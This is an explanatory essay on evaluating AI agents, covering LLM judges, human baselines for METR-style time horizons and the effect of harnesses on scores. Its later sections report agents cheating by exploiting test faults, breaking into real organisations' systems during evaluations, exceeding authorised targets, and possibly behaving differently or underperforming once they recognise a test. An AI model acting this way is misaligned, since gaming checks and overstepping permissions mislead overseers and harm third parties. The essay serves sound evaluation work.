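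FinProBench has a similar weakness. Four judges from different model families reached a kappa of 0.76 on its 20 tasks, but no finance professionals graded the work. Wang and colleagues had also revised or removed criteria that graders disagreed about, which raises agreement and may remove some of the hardest judgments. Professionals' documents scored 73.7 points, against 70.3, 70.2 and 69.6 for those of three agents, but the differences are within the margin of error. The comparison was fair to the agents because the team took its criteria from other documents of the same kind. A rubric based on the professional's own document would almost guarantee that the professional won.

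Models can agree with each other more than experts do because they share habits. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three models and three examiners mark the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. The average kappa was 0.71 between models and 0.47 between examiners. Most of the difference came from three answers that depended on a point the regulations don't cover. The examiners had good reason to disagree there, and the models' agreement doesn't show that their marks were right.

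Judges tend to agree more with people when they answer specific questions. In Odysseys, the kappa between a judge and people was 0.51 when the judge gave one verdict on a whole run and 0.79 when it checked each criterion separately. The people had also marked the runs criterion by criterion, which gave the second method an advantage. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, reports a median kappa of 0.78 across ten studies, with lower values for rubrics that cover several qualities at once.

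A model judge that works well on people's writing may still fail on writing by models. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, a model judge could stand in for a human reviewer on answers written by people but not on answers written by models. Its average mark was almost identical to the reviewers', so comparing only the overall averages would have hidden the problem. The reviewers often disagreed with each other, with an average of 23.9 points between the highest and lowest marks for the same answer.

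### Checking a judge before relying on it

To find out whether a model judge can replace the finance manager, the evaluator needs a set of runs that people have graded. The runs should come from several agents and include borderline cases as well as obvious failures, because a judge can grade obvious failures correctly and still be unreliable on borderline cases, where its accuracy matters more.

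At least two people should grade each run independently, without seeing the judge's verdict. Their agreement with each other is the standard for the judge. If two finance managers reach a kappa of only 0.5, the evaluator can't expect the judge to agree with either of them much more often, and should probably clarify the criteria first.

*DeepSurvey* (2026), which tests systems that write surveys of research, compares how often its judge agrees with experts to how often the experts agree with each other. The average kappa was 0.65 between the judge and each expert, and 0.70 between experts. The study also replaced one expert on the panel with the judge, and the panel's overall agreement barely changed. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had five experts check its judges. For each of the three scores, agreement between judge and experts fell within the range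 of agreement between pairs of experts.

The evaluator should then look at the disagreements one by one. Passing accounts that both managers would refuse to sign is more serious than rejecting a few good ones. The evaluator should also check whether the judge is harsher on some agents than others, since this would distort the ranking even if the average score were right.

Planted errors are another useful test for a model judge, as for any grader. The evaluator can also rewrite a poor closing note in more confident language without changing the facts. If the judge then gives the note a higher score, it is rewarding style. In LH-Bench's second set of tasks, educational videos and presentations, the judge preferred one agent's work in about 48% of comparisons, while experts preferred it in 34%. Gupta and Chandwani suspect the judge gave too much weight to polish and too little to accuracy.

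Changing the judge model or its instructions means repeating these checks. New agents call for at least a partial repeat, because they may make errors that weren't in the original sample.

### Rubrics for "planning" and "communication"

Graders can agree on a score that doesn't measure the quality it is named for. Employers found this problem in assessment centres, where job candidates complete several exercises, such as a group discussion, a role play and a tray of letters to deal with. After each exercise, assessors rate the same qualities, which might include planning and communication.

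If these ratings measured stable qualities, a candidate's planning score in one exercise should resemble their planning score in the next. In 1982, Paul Sackett and George Dreher found that the ratings mostly clustered by exercise rather than by quality. Someone who did well in the group discussion tended to get high ratings for everything in it, but might get low ratings for the same qualities in the role play. *A further examination of the constructs* found the same pattern in two new sets of data and in three studies by other researchers.

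Researchers still disagree about what this means. *Why Assessment Centers Do Not Work the Way They Are Supposed To*, a review of 25 years of research, concludes that candidates really behave differently in different exercises. On this view, the assessors may be describing what they see accurately, but there is little general "planning" for them to rate. Monahan (2011) attributes the failure to find the intended qualities to the method of analysis, and recommends using ratings of specific behaviours. *Exercises and Dimensions are the Currency of Assessment Centers* (2011) takes a middle position, because it found effects of broad qualities, exercises and general performance in four samples.

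Kuncel and Sackett (2014), in *Resolving the Assessment Center Construct Validity Problem (as We Know It)*, argue that critics have wrongly focused on ratings from single exercises, which are only steps towards an overall rating. Combining exercises helps because the effects specific to each one partly cancel out. Suppose a candidate's general planning ability accounts for 20% of the variation in ratings from a single exercise, and effects specific to that exercise account for the other 80%. In an average over four exercises, ability accounts for half of the variation, and over 16 exercises it accounts for 80%. The 2024 article *Assessment centers do not measure competencies* rejects this defence. It uses studies that separate the sources of variation in ratings to argue that the ratings do not capture the intended qualities.

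The dispute matters for evaluators who want to report that an agent scores 8 out of 10 for planning. If they base the score on one month end, it may mostly reflect how well the agent coped with that month's accounts. Agreement between graders doesn't rule this out. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), human experts who rated conversations for project management and conflict resolution reached a kappa of 0.45 to 0.64, even after several rounds of training, and a model judge did about as well. But even if two graders agree that an agent planned well in one conversation, it may plan badly in the next.

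Before reporting a planning score, an evaluator should check that planning scores from different tasks agree with one another more than with communication scores from the same task. If they don't, the evaluator should report specific actions, such as whether the agent checked for missing invoices before correcting the ledger. Having the judge mark each criterion separately, as in Odysseys, may also help, because a judge that reads the whole rubric at once may let one good impression affect every score.

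### Paying for the grading

Human grading takes a lot of time, so evaluators need to budget for it. *Benchmarking real work* suggests a rough target, credited to Thomas Kwa, of about 20 gradings per task, each taking about 5% of the time a human spent on the task.

Suppose a month end takes the clerk ten hours (all numbers here are illustrative). Each grading should then take half an hour, the same as the review in the wholesaler's claim. Grading one run of each of the 24 tasks takes 12 hours, and grading 20 runs of each takes 240 hours.

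The evaluator uses the share of accounts that a finance manager would sign as the main score, because that is what the claim is about. A program checks the ledger, and a model judge applies a rubric with ten criteria, four of them compulsory, to explain why accounts fail. Two finance managers independently grade 60 runs from three agents, which takes 60 hours of their time. The evaluator will let the judge predict the managers' decisions on other runs only if the judge agrees with each manager about as well as the managers agree with each other. Even then, a manager will grade the borderline runs and a random sample of the rest.

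## Measuring how people do on the same tasks

The finance managers' decisions show how many of the agent's accounts they would sign. To judge whether that number is good, the evaluator needs to know how many they would sign if a competent accountant had prepared the accounts, and how long the accountant would take. A human baseline measures both and shows whether people can do the tasks at all.

These uses need different data. A single success proves that a task is solvable, whoever achieved it. Kwa and colleagues left many successful attempts out of their timings because METR's own staff had made them or the conditions had been different. Setting a standard of quality requires failures as well as successes, from people like those who normally do the work. Measuring a task's length requires carefully timing several people, because some work much faster than others.

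### Choosing the people and the conditions

METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who have about five years' experience on average. METR researcher David Rein explains in the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026) that timing randomly chosen people would reveal little, because nobody would give them this work in real life.

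His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that timing only people who can do a task hides how rare those people are. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand may take a couple of minutes, and someone who has learned how to solve a simple differential equation may take just as long to do so. Rein replies that METR leaves expertise out on purpose. Models can already answer exam questions that very few people can, yet they struggle with ordinary jobs that have many steps. METR therefore wants to measure something closer to the number of actions a task requires, though Rein admits that this is hard to define.

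People generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, but the evaluator has to decide whether they may use AI. For HCAST, METR recorded people's screens and discarded attempts that used forbidden AI tools. For RE-Bench, METR allowed AI, which may have raised the scores that agents have to match. The wholesaler's clerk may use an AI assistant, so a baseline with AI would be a fair comparison for her employer. A researcher tracking progress over several years should probably forbid it, because human times would otherwise shrink as the assistants improved.

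People also have different goals in the two collections. In HCAST, they try to reach a target score as quickly as possible, while in RE-Bench they have eight hours to get the best score they can. Each RE-Bench task counts as eight hours long, and an agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Fixing the time and measuring quality suits open-ended work, because people could always improve it further.

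Pay affects how people use their time. Witkin writes in *Against the METR graph* that METR paid participants $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses. Anyone who succeeded got a bonus of half their hourly rate times the average time people spent on the task, and the fastest person got a bonus of their full rate times that average. Witkin argues that most people would still have earned more by working slowly, since only one person per task could win the speed bonus.

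It isn't clear that contractors earn more by taking longer. For an engineer paid $80 an hour on a task that takes four hours on average, the speed bonus is $320, so an extra hour of work pays only if it lowers the chance of winning the bonus by less than 25 percentage points. It doesn't pay if the engineer could spend that hour on another task at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues worry instead that contractors had a reason to guess or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more.

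Giving up early makes people look less capable than they are. METR paid people to spend up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues calculated these people's time horizon the same way as for agents and got about 1.5 hours, rather than the roughly eight one might expect. They consider this result artificially low.

An outside analysis, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, shows how much this can matter. It compares agents directly with METR's human results, and by that measure Claude has practically caught up with people. But if better-motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon by the same measure would be 35.9 minutes. The estimated date when AI reaches human level would change much less, from early to late 2026.

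The evaluator also has to decide how many people should try each task. An agent can start fresh on every attempt, but a person remembers the first one, so each further attempt needs another person. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that 80% of individual times fall within a factor of about three of the task's "true" length. If one person takes two hours, the true length could easily be anywhere from 40 minutes to six hours. By the same estimate, combining the times of three people narrows the factor to about 1.8.

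Since all these choices affect the result, evaluators should publish them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks for the number of people, their qualifications, how the evaluator recruited them, what resources they had, and any differences between their test and the AI's. Evaluators who have no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

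### From several times to one length

Suppose three people complete a task in 1, 2 and 8 hours. The arithmetic mean is (1 + 2 + 8) / 3, or 3 hours 40 minutes. The geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 8, or about 2 hours 31 minutes. If the slowest person had needed 16 hours instead of 8, the arithmetic mean would have risen by 73% and the geometric mean by only 26%.

METR uses the geometric mean of the successful times because people's times tend to differ by multiples, and it doesn't want a few very slow attempts to dominate. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts agents' success better. One of the paper's main authors, replying to critics for METR in January 2026, estimated that using the arithmetic mean would increase the measured task lengths by about 25%.

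Which mean is better depends on the purpose. The geometric mean describes a typical attempt well. An employer who wants to know how many hours of wages an agent could save should use the arithmetic mean, because the company pays for all eight of the slow worker's hours.

Both means exclude people who never finished. Of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 succeeded, and on the longer tasks the success rate was often below half. Dropping the failures shortens the measured length because slow people are more likely to run out of time or give up. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an extreme example in which one task takes people from 1 to 10 hours and another takes from 1 to 100. With an eight-hour limit, successful attempts at both tasks take between one and eight hours, so the two tasks appear equally long.

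Survival analysis can make use of the failures. Medical researchers developed it for studies that end while some patients are still alive, when they know only that those patients lived at least until the study ended. Similarly, if a fourth person works on the task for six hours and stops without a solution, the evaluator knows only that this person would have needed more than six hours.

Assuming times vary as widely as METR estimates, about 13% of people would need more than six hours if the typical time were 2.5 hours, and about 41% would if it were 5 hours. The failed attempt is therefore evidence that the typical time is longer than 2.5 hours. The evaluator chooses the typical time that makes all four results together most likely. This is about 3.5 hours, an hour more than the geometric mean of the three successes.

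This calculation assumes that people stop for reasons unrelated to how much work they have left. Someone who stops because they are stuck probably has more work left than most people still working after six hours, so even 3.5 hours may be too short. But someone who lacked a necessary skill might never have finished, so their failure is weak evidence of how long the task takes a qualified person. Kwa and colleagues dropped failed attempts partly because many seemed to result from boredom, interruptions or the wrong expertise. Rein adds that survival analysis would need more people per task. In March 2026, METR listed failed attempts among the things its statistical model still didn't account for.

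### The same job for a newcomer and an insider

METR's contractors know their field but not the particular project, which helps explain why they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own software to do the same jobs. The table shows the jobs for which Kwa and colleagues had times from both groups.

| Job | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that stopped with a missing-file error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16.2 |
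| Change how a statistical step weights its data | 20 minutes | 113 minutes, with changes still needed | 5.7 |
| Make another small fix (the contractor had a slightly different version) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 13.8 |
| Add comments to ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 18.6 |

Four jobs are too few for a general ratio, and three of them took a maintainer only five minutes. A newcomer has to learn about the project before starting even a tiny job, so the ratio may be smaller for longer work. A second check by Kwa and colleagues fits this explanation. SWE-bench Verified includes estimates of how long each repair would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four repairs estimated at under 15 minutes, and two to three hours on two repairs estimated at one to four hours.

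A "two-hour task" therefore has no fixed meaning until the evaluator specifies who would take two hours to do it. METR recommends thinking of a new hire or freelancer with little or no knowledge of the project. Witkin concludes from the comparison that METR's times are inflated and make agents look more capable than they are. That is true if people take a two-hour horizon to mean two hours of an experienced employee's work. But contractors may still be the right people to time, because the agent is also new to the project. In METR's comparison, the models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times suggested, while the maintainers' times made the jobs look too easy.

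The wholesaler may need both figures. An outside accountant's time is a fairer comparison for an agent that has never seen the company's books, but the clerk's time is what the company would save.

### Criticism of METR's baselines

Witkin's other main objection is that METR timed too few people. There were about three successful attempts per HCAST task on average. The 140 engineers each attempted about four tasks, and METR found most of the engineers through its employees' professional networks. Witkin also points out that METR's error bars come from resampling the tasks and runs, so they leave out the uncertainty in the human times.

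METR replied, in the discussion of the task contributor's notes, that timing people had already cost more than $150,000. It also tested the effect of random errors in the human times by multiplying every task's length by a random factor, and found little effect on the long-term trend. This answers the objection for the trend, but a few bad times can still distort a single model's horizon.

The longest tasks are a more serious problem, because most of them have never had a successful timed attempt. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks, reports measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The rest have estimates, and METR found that only 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. For one such task, according to the contributor's notes, METR based its estimate mainly on the hours that the contributor's own tester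 reported, and paid both of them more for a higher number. METR's data list the easy version of that task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

Noise in these estimates probably makes the longest tasks look too long, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if someone overestimated it. When METR capped every task at eight hours, recent models' horizons fell by 10–15%. A statistical correction for the noise suggested a reduction of about 30% for the leading models, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Dropping failed attempts has the opposite effect, making tasks look too short, and nobody knows which error is larger.

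When the contributor repeated METR's analysis without the tasks whose lengths METR had estimated, the trend hardly changed. The estimates may have been good, or most of those tasks may have been so hard that no model solved them, in which case their exact lengths made little difference. If the second explanation is right, the result is less reassuring now that agents can complete some tasks of that length.

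### Errors in the level and errors in the trend

If every human time is overestimated by a factor of two, every horizon is too, but the horizons still double at the same rate. METR therefore has more confidence in the trend than in any single horizon. The trend also matters more for forecasts. Kwa and colleagues give an example that starts from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1. Halving that starting horizon delays the forecast arrival of a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long delays it by 4.8 years.

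Witkin argues that the errors are unlikely to be the same for all tasks. People with the right expertise might do long tasks much faster but could hardly speed up very short ones. METR would then have overstated how fast horizons grow. If the measured horizon doubles *n* times over some period, and the overestimate of task lengths grows by a factor of *f* over the same range, then:

true doubling time = measured doubling time × n / (n − log₂ f)

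METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13.3 doublings. If the times are right for the shortest tasks but five times too long for the longest, a doubling time of seven months becomes about 8.5 months. The same error matters much more over a short period. If it builds up while horizons grow fiftyfold (5.6 doublings), a doubling time of three months becomes about five. METR concedes this point in its January 2026 reply and credits it to a colleague, Tom Cunningham. Wrong lengths for the long tasks could have led METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

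If knowing a project mainly speeds up short jobs, times from insiders could make progress look faster than times from contractors would, the reverse of what Witkin expects. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The estimated times for SWE-bench Verified were much too short for newcomers on easy repairs but about right on longer ones, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the short estimates explain part of the difference.

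A reader commented under the article in Transformer that the graph must contain some information and should change people's views at least a little. Witkin replied that it should not change them at all, beyond confirming that AI is improving at software engineering, and added that other benchmarks with similar trends often rely on guessed times too. This goes too far for the long-term trend, because even an 18-fold error would leave most of the growth intact. Horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2 to nearly two hours for o3, a factor of more than 3,000. The criticism is much stronger against treating one model's horizon as exact, or against inferring a change in the pace of progress from a year or two of data.

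For the supplier accounts, the second accountant has shown that all 24 month ends are solvable. The evaluator has three outside accountants, each with about five years' experience, attempt eight of them (all numbers illustrative). They get the same files and instructions as the agent, a limit of 20 hours and no AI tools. The evaluator pays a fixed fee per month end, plus a bonus if a finance manager would sign the accounts. The managers grade these accounts mixed in with the agent's, without knowing who prepared them. The evaluator reports how many accounts the managers would sign, the geometric mean of the successful times, and a second time estimate that includes the failed attempts. The evaluator also reports how long the company's own clerk took on the same month ends.

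## Running the agent and reading what it did

The evaluator can now run an agent on the 24 month ends, grade its work, and compare the results with those of the three accountants. The agent's score will depend partly on the harness, on how much text the model may produce before it has to stop, and on what the evaluator counts as cheating. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Without it, a low score may only mean that the evaluator set the model up badly.

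### METR's procedure

In the mid-2026 version of its time horizons page, METR described how it runs an evaluation. Staff first connect the model and find out how it behaves. For an unreleased model, they set up access controls and deal with unfamiliar behaviour in its interface. For an openly available model, they look for a company that runs it correctly and, because METR's tasks are private, stores none of the data.

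Evaluators then tune the setup on a small set of development tasks, kept separate from the tasks used for scoring. They choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the agent's ability. Suppose the supplier-accounts agent keeps missing duplicate invoices, and the evaluator adds a reminder to look for them. The agent's score on those month ends will rise, but the evaluator has given away part of the answer. The evaluator can tell whether the agent has become better at the job only by testing it on month ends that weren't used for tuning.

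METR starts six independent runs of each test task, or about 1,000 in all. Each run has a time limit and a limit on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The runs should take about a day, but METR often has to restart some of them because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair.

After the runs, staff check whether the agent had enough tokens and look for runs in which it may have cheated. Language models and keyword searches flag some of these runs, and staff find others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide which scores to change. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

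In November 2026, METR published a new capability report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The report adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People will probably need more time to review runs on such tasks.

### Finding out why a run failed

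The harness records everything the model writes, every tool it uses and every result it gets back. Reading this record is the main way to find out whether a failure came from the model or from the test conditions.

An evaluator can look for faults in a harness by finding tasks on which the same model does much worse in that harness than in another. METR (2026) did this when it tested Claude Code and Codex, the programming harnesses sold by Anthropic and OpenAI. In some of the failed runs, the agent had answered correctly but the scoring program had rejected its answer because it contained a space or a line break, so METR corrected those scores.

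METR checks the token limit by plotting the success rate against the number of tokens used, counting runs still unfinished at each point as failures. If the curve levels off well before the limit, more tokens would probably not help. If it jumps just before the limit, agents may be rushing to submit whatever they have. The curve for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million, and the time horizon barely changed.

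Instructions can also cause failures. GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex by offering to do more, though no user was present. An agent that works as though a user will reply may stop early with a question that no one will answer. The evaluator can test for this by telling the agent that it is working alone and must finish without help, then rerunning the same tasks.

Some failures are harder to attribute to either the model or its scaffold. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan in Claude Code, recognised at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. That looks like bad judgment by the model, but Claude Code also prompts models to keep to-do lists, which may have encouraged it to stick to the plan. To find out, the evaluator would have to remove only that prompt and rerun the task several times, since a single success could be luck.

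### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of simple turn-based games, shows how much a harness can matter. The games come without instructions, so the agent has to work out both the rules and the goal. The agent's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people.

In mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how staff read the runs and found two causes of the low score in the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises older material. On the public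 games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens.

OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, found an even larger difference when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model keeps. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for six levels of reasoning effort, four of which are shown here.

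| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two scores usually quoted, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. This makes little difference here, because the gap at maximum effort is still 36 points. It is more misleading to compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own coverage had made this comparison without mentioning the harness. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

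ARC Prize defends the Standard harness, arguing that it treats all developers alike and that a future general intelligence should be able to cope with it. OpenAI recommends testing models with the same settings as its products. Each approach supports a different claim. The Standard harness shows what models can do under one fixed set of restrictions, although these may hurt some models more than others. A company that plans to use Astra with its reasoning preserved learns more from the score obtained that way. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

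### When the ranking depends on the harness

ARC-AGI-3 consists of games, and its Standard harness is unusually restrictive. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) instead compared five ordinary harnesses on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant or checking freight charges. A typical task pairs a request of about 43 words with 188 files, some of them outdated or contradictory. Twelve models attempted each task three times at each of three effort levels in every harness, except for one model-harness combination that the team left out, for a total of 53,100 runs.

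On average, the harness hardly mattered. Average pass rates ranged from 42.9% to 45.2% across the five harnesses and from 18.8% to 62.5% across the models. The choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of harness for 0.4%. The rest came from particular combinations of the two and from chance.

These averages hide effects that partly cancel out. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 percentage points in a harness called Pi, but lost to it by 7.6 points in Claude Code. Including very weak models also makes the harness look less important, because it widens the differences between models. Among the five best models, the harness accounted for 16.5% of the variation and the model for 65.6%.

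The records suggest what went wrong in some combinations of model and harness. Meta's Muse Wonder Full passed 56.0% of its runs in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code, where Koc and colleagues classed 18.9% of its runs as having left no files. That points to a problem between the model and the harness. Missing files don't explain why Astra also did badly in Claude Code, since fewer than 1% of its runs there left none.

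In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant for a group and name the files that determined the choice. It picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 runs but passed in only 152, and 331 runs failed only because the agent didn't name the required files. GPT-6.1 Sol failed this way in eight of nine runs in the Codex harness, but in only one of nine in the OpenClaw harness. Its decisions were equally good in both, but the harness seems to have changed how it reported its work.

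Koc and colleagues also graded safety, for example whether the agent kept private information out of a reply. Of the runs that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% failed at least one safety criterion. In a freight task much like the supplier accounts, the agent recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment in 40.3% of all runs.

The 9.9% may be too high. Some of the safety criteria also fail an agent for not mentioning a point, so they partly measure how complete the answer is. When people checked a sample of the judge's verdicts, they confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures it had reported. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also one of the models under test. The paper has another conflict of interest because several of its authors maintain OpenClaw.

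More reasoning usually raised scores. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 19.1 points higher at its highest effort level than at its lowest, but Gemini 4 Carbon scored 4.1 points lower. An evaluator who wants a model's best performance should therefore try several effort levels on the development tasks.

### Choosing a harness

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached a different conclusion about how much harnesses matter. They used results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs models in more than one harness on each of several benchmarks. They found that the harness explained more of the variation in scores than the model did, after allowing for cost and differences between benchmarks. Changing the harness also reordered the models substantially on most of the benchmarks.

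The two results are compatible because the studies compared different kinds of harness. Most of the harnesses in the Leaderboard's data were built for a single benchmark, whereas ShellBench used general-purpose harnesses with their default tools. Claude Opus carried out Gundlach and colleagues' analysis under their guidance. They describe it as a first pass and warn that the specialised harnesses may fit their benchmarks too closely.

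MacAgentBench, a benchmark of tasks on Apple computers, shows how this can happen. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 73.7% of tasks in OpenClaw, but only 39.2% when it had just screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard. GPT-5.4 scored higher than Claude in the simpler setup. Most of OpenClaw's advantage came from its ready-made recipes for common chores. On tasks without a recipe, most models did worse in OpenClaw than in the simpler setup.

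If the wholesaler's product includes a recipe for reconciling supplier accounts, the evaluator should leave it in, because the company would use it too. But the score would then be poor evidence of how the agent would handle a finance job that has no recipe.

Gundlach and colleagues recommend using the harness that people will use if the aim is to predict ordinary performance. To find out what a model can do at its best, they recommend trying several harnesses and taking the highest score. The evaluator should choose the best harness using the development tasks, because the highest of several scores on the test tasks is likely to be partly luck.

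In April 2026, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that METR's choice of harness had led it to underestimate the best AI systems, because it hadn't tested models in Claude Code or Codex. The post withdrew this point after a reader said that METR had done so.

That test, in February 2026, compared the commercial harnesses with two of METR's own. In ReAct, the simpler one, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. In Triframe, several copies of the model propose actions, others rate the proposals, and the harness carries out the best one. METR resampled its results many times to see how often each harness produced the longer time horizon. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code did better than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex did better than Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

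METR's explanation is that people normally use the commercial harnesses interactively, checking the work as it goes, whereas its tasks run unattended. By mid-2026, METR's published procedure listed Claude Code and Codex among the harnesses staff choose from during development.

The complaint was therefore wrong about what METR had done, but the question behind it is still open because METR tested only two models this way in February, and both are now old. On the mid-2026 leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% in Codex and 78.2% in the benchmark's own harness. Claude Fable 5 scored 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in the benchmark's harness. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the gap for GPT-5.5 is fairly convincing, but the gap for Claude Fable 5 could be chance.

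### How to count cheating

An agent can also get a high score without doing the work. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating when the model exploits faults in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In June 2026, METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in ReAct. The model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating runs.

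| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the evaluation is meant to check whether the agent did the work it was given. If it is meant to measure ability, this scoring underestimates an agent that could have solved the task honestly but took a shortcut.

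Leaving out the runs in which the agent cheated assumes that it would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of the same length. But if an agent cheats mainly when it is stuck, as it may, the remaining runs make it look more capable than it is. In this case, the rule also left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a long horizon.

Finding a fault in the test may take considerable skill, but it is a different skill from doing the task, and counting cheating as success confuses the two. For example, if a wholesaler's agent found a way to make incorrect accounts pass the checks, the wholesaler would still have incorrect accounts.

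METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. They depend on which runs it recognised as cheating and how it counted them, and any cheating it missed would still count as success. METR also considers its tasks reliable only up to 16 hours, and the two higher figures are far beyond that. Instead, it used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. This evidence is less independent because OpenAI supplied part of it. OpenAI also had to approve the report, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

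The choice of rule affects comparisons between models too, because some models cheat much more than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a test by the Center for AI Safety. The estimated probability of cheating on this test is 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok. If the two models differed as much on another benchmark, counting cheating as failure would lower Grok's score far more than Claude's.

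METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence these rates, and Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's creators, told IT Brew that an instruction such as "Do your own work" sometimes helps. When an evaluator finds cheating, the best response is usually to repair the fault, state the rule clearly and run the task again. If that isn't possible, the evaluator should report the score under more than one rule.

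### Keeping the agent inside the test

Some agents have broken into real systems outside the test environment. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported.

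An evaluator therefore has to isolate the test environment, even for office work. The supplier-accounts agent should not be able to email real suppliers, and the files should contain no working passwords or bank details. Telling the agent to stay within the copied mailbox is not enough, because it might not follow the instruction. Someone should check the isolation before the first run and be able to stop the runs at any time.

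After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will exceed its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. That is encouraging, but a model might also stay within its limits because it recognises the test.

### Models that recognise a test

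Using a test to predict how an agent will perform in ordinary use assumes that it behaves in much the same way in both. A model that recognises a test may take more care than usual, check for planted mistakes, or deliberately do badly. If the supplier-accounts agent searches for duplicate invoices only because a test is likely to contain them, it will find fewer in a real month end than its score suggests.

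METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment, but it didn't report how often. In an older study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models can tell tests from real use by showing them records of both. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Newer models may well be better at this. Because the researchers asked models directly whether each record was a test, the figure doesn't show how often models think about the question while they work, or whether thinking about it changes what they do.

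Evaluators can search the records for remarks about being tested and compare those runs with the others. Any difference is hard to interpret, because a model may be more likely to suspect a test when the task is strange or difficult. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. A better check is to remove signs of a test, such as obviously fake company names, and run the same tasks again. If the score changes, the original version was probably a poor guide to the model's behaviour in ordinary use.

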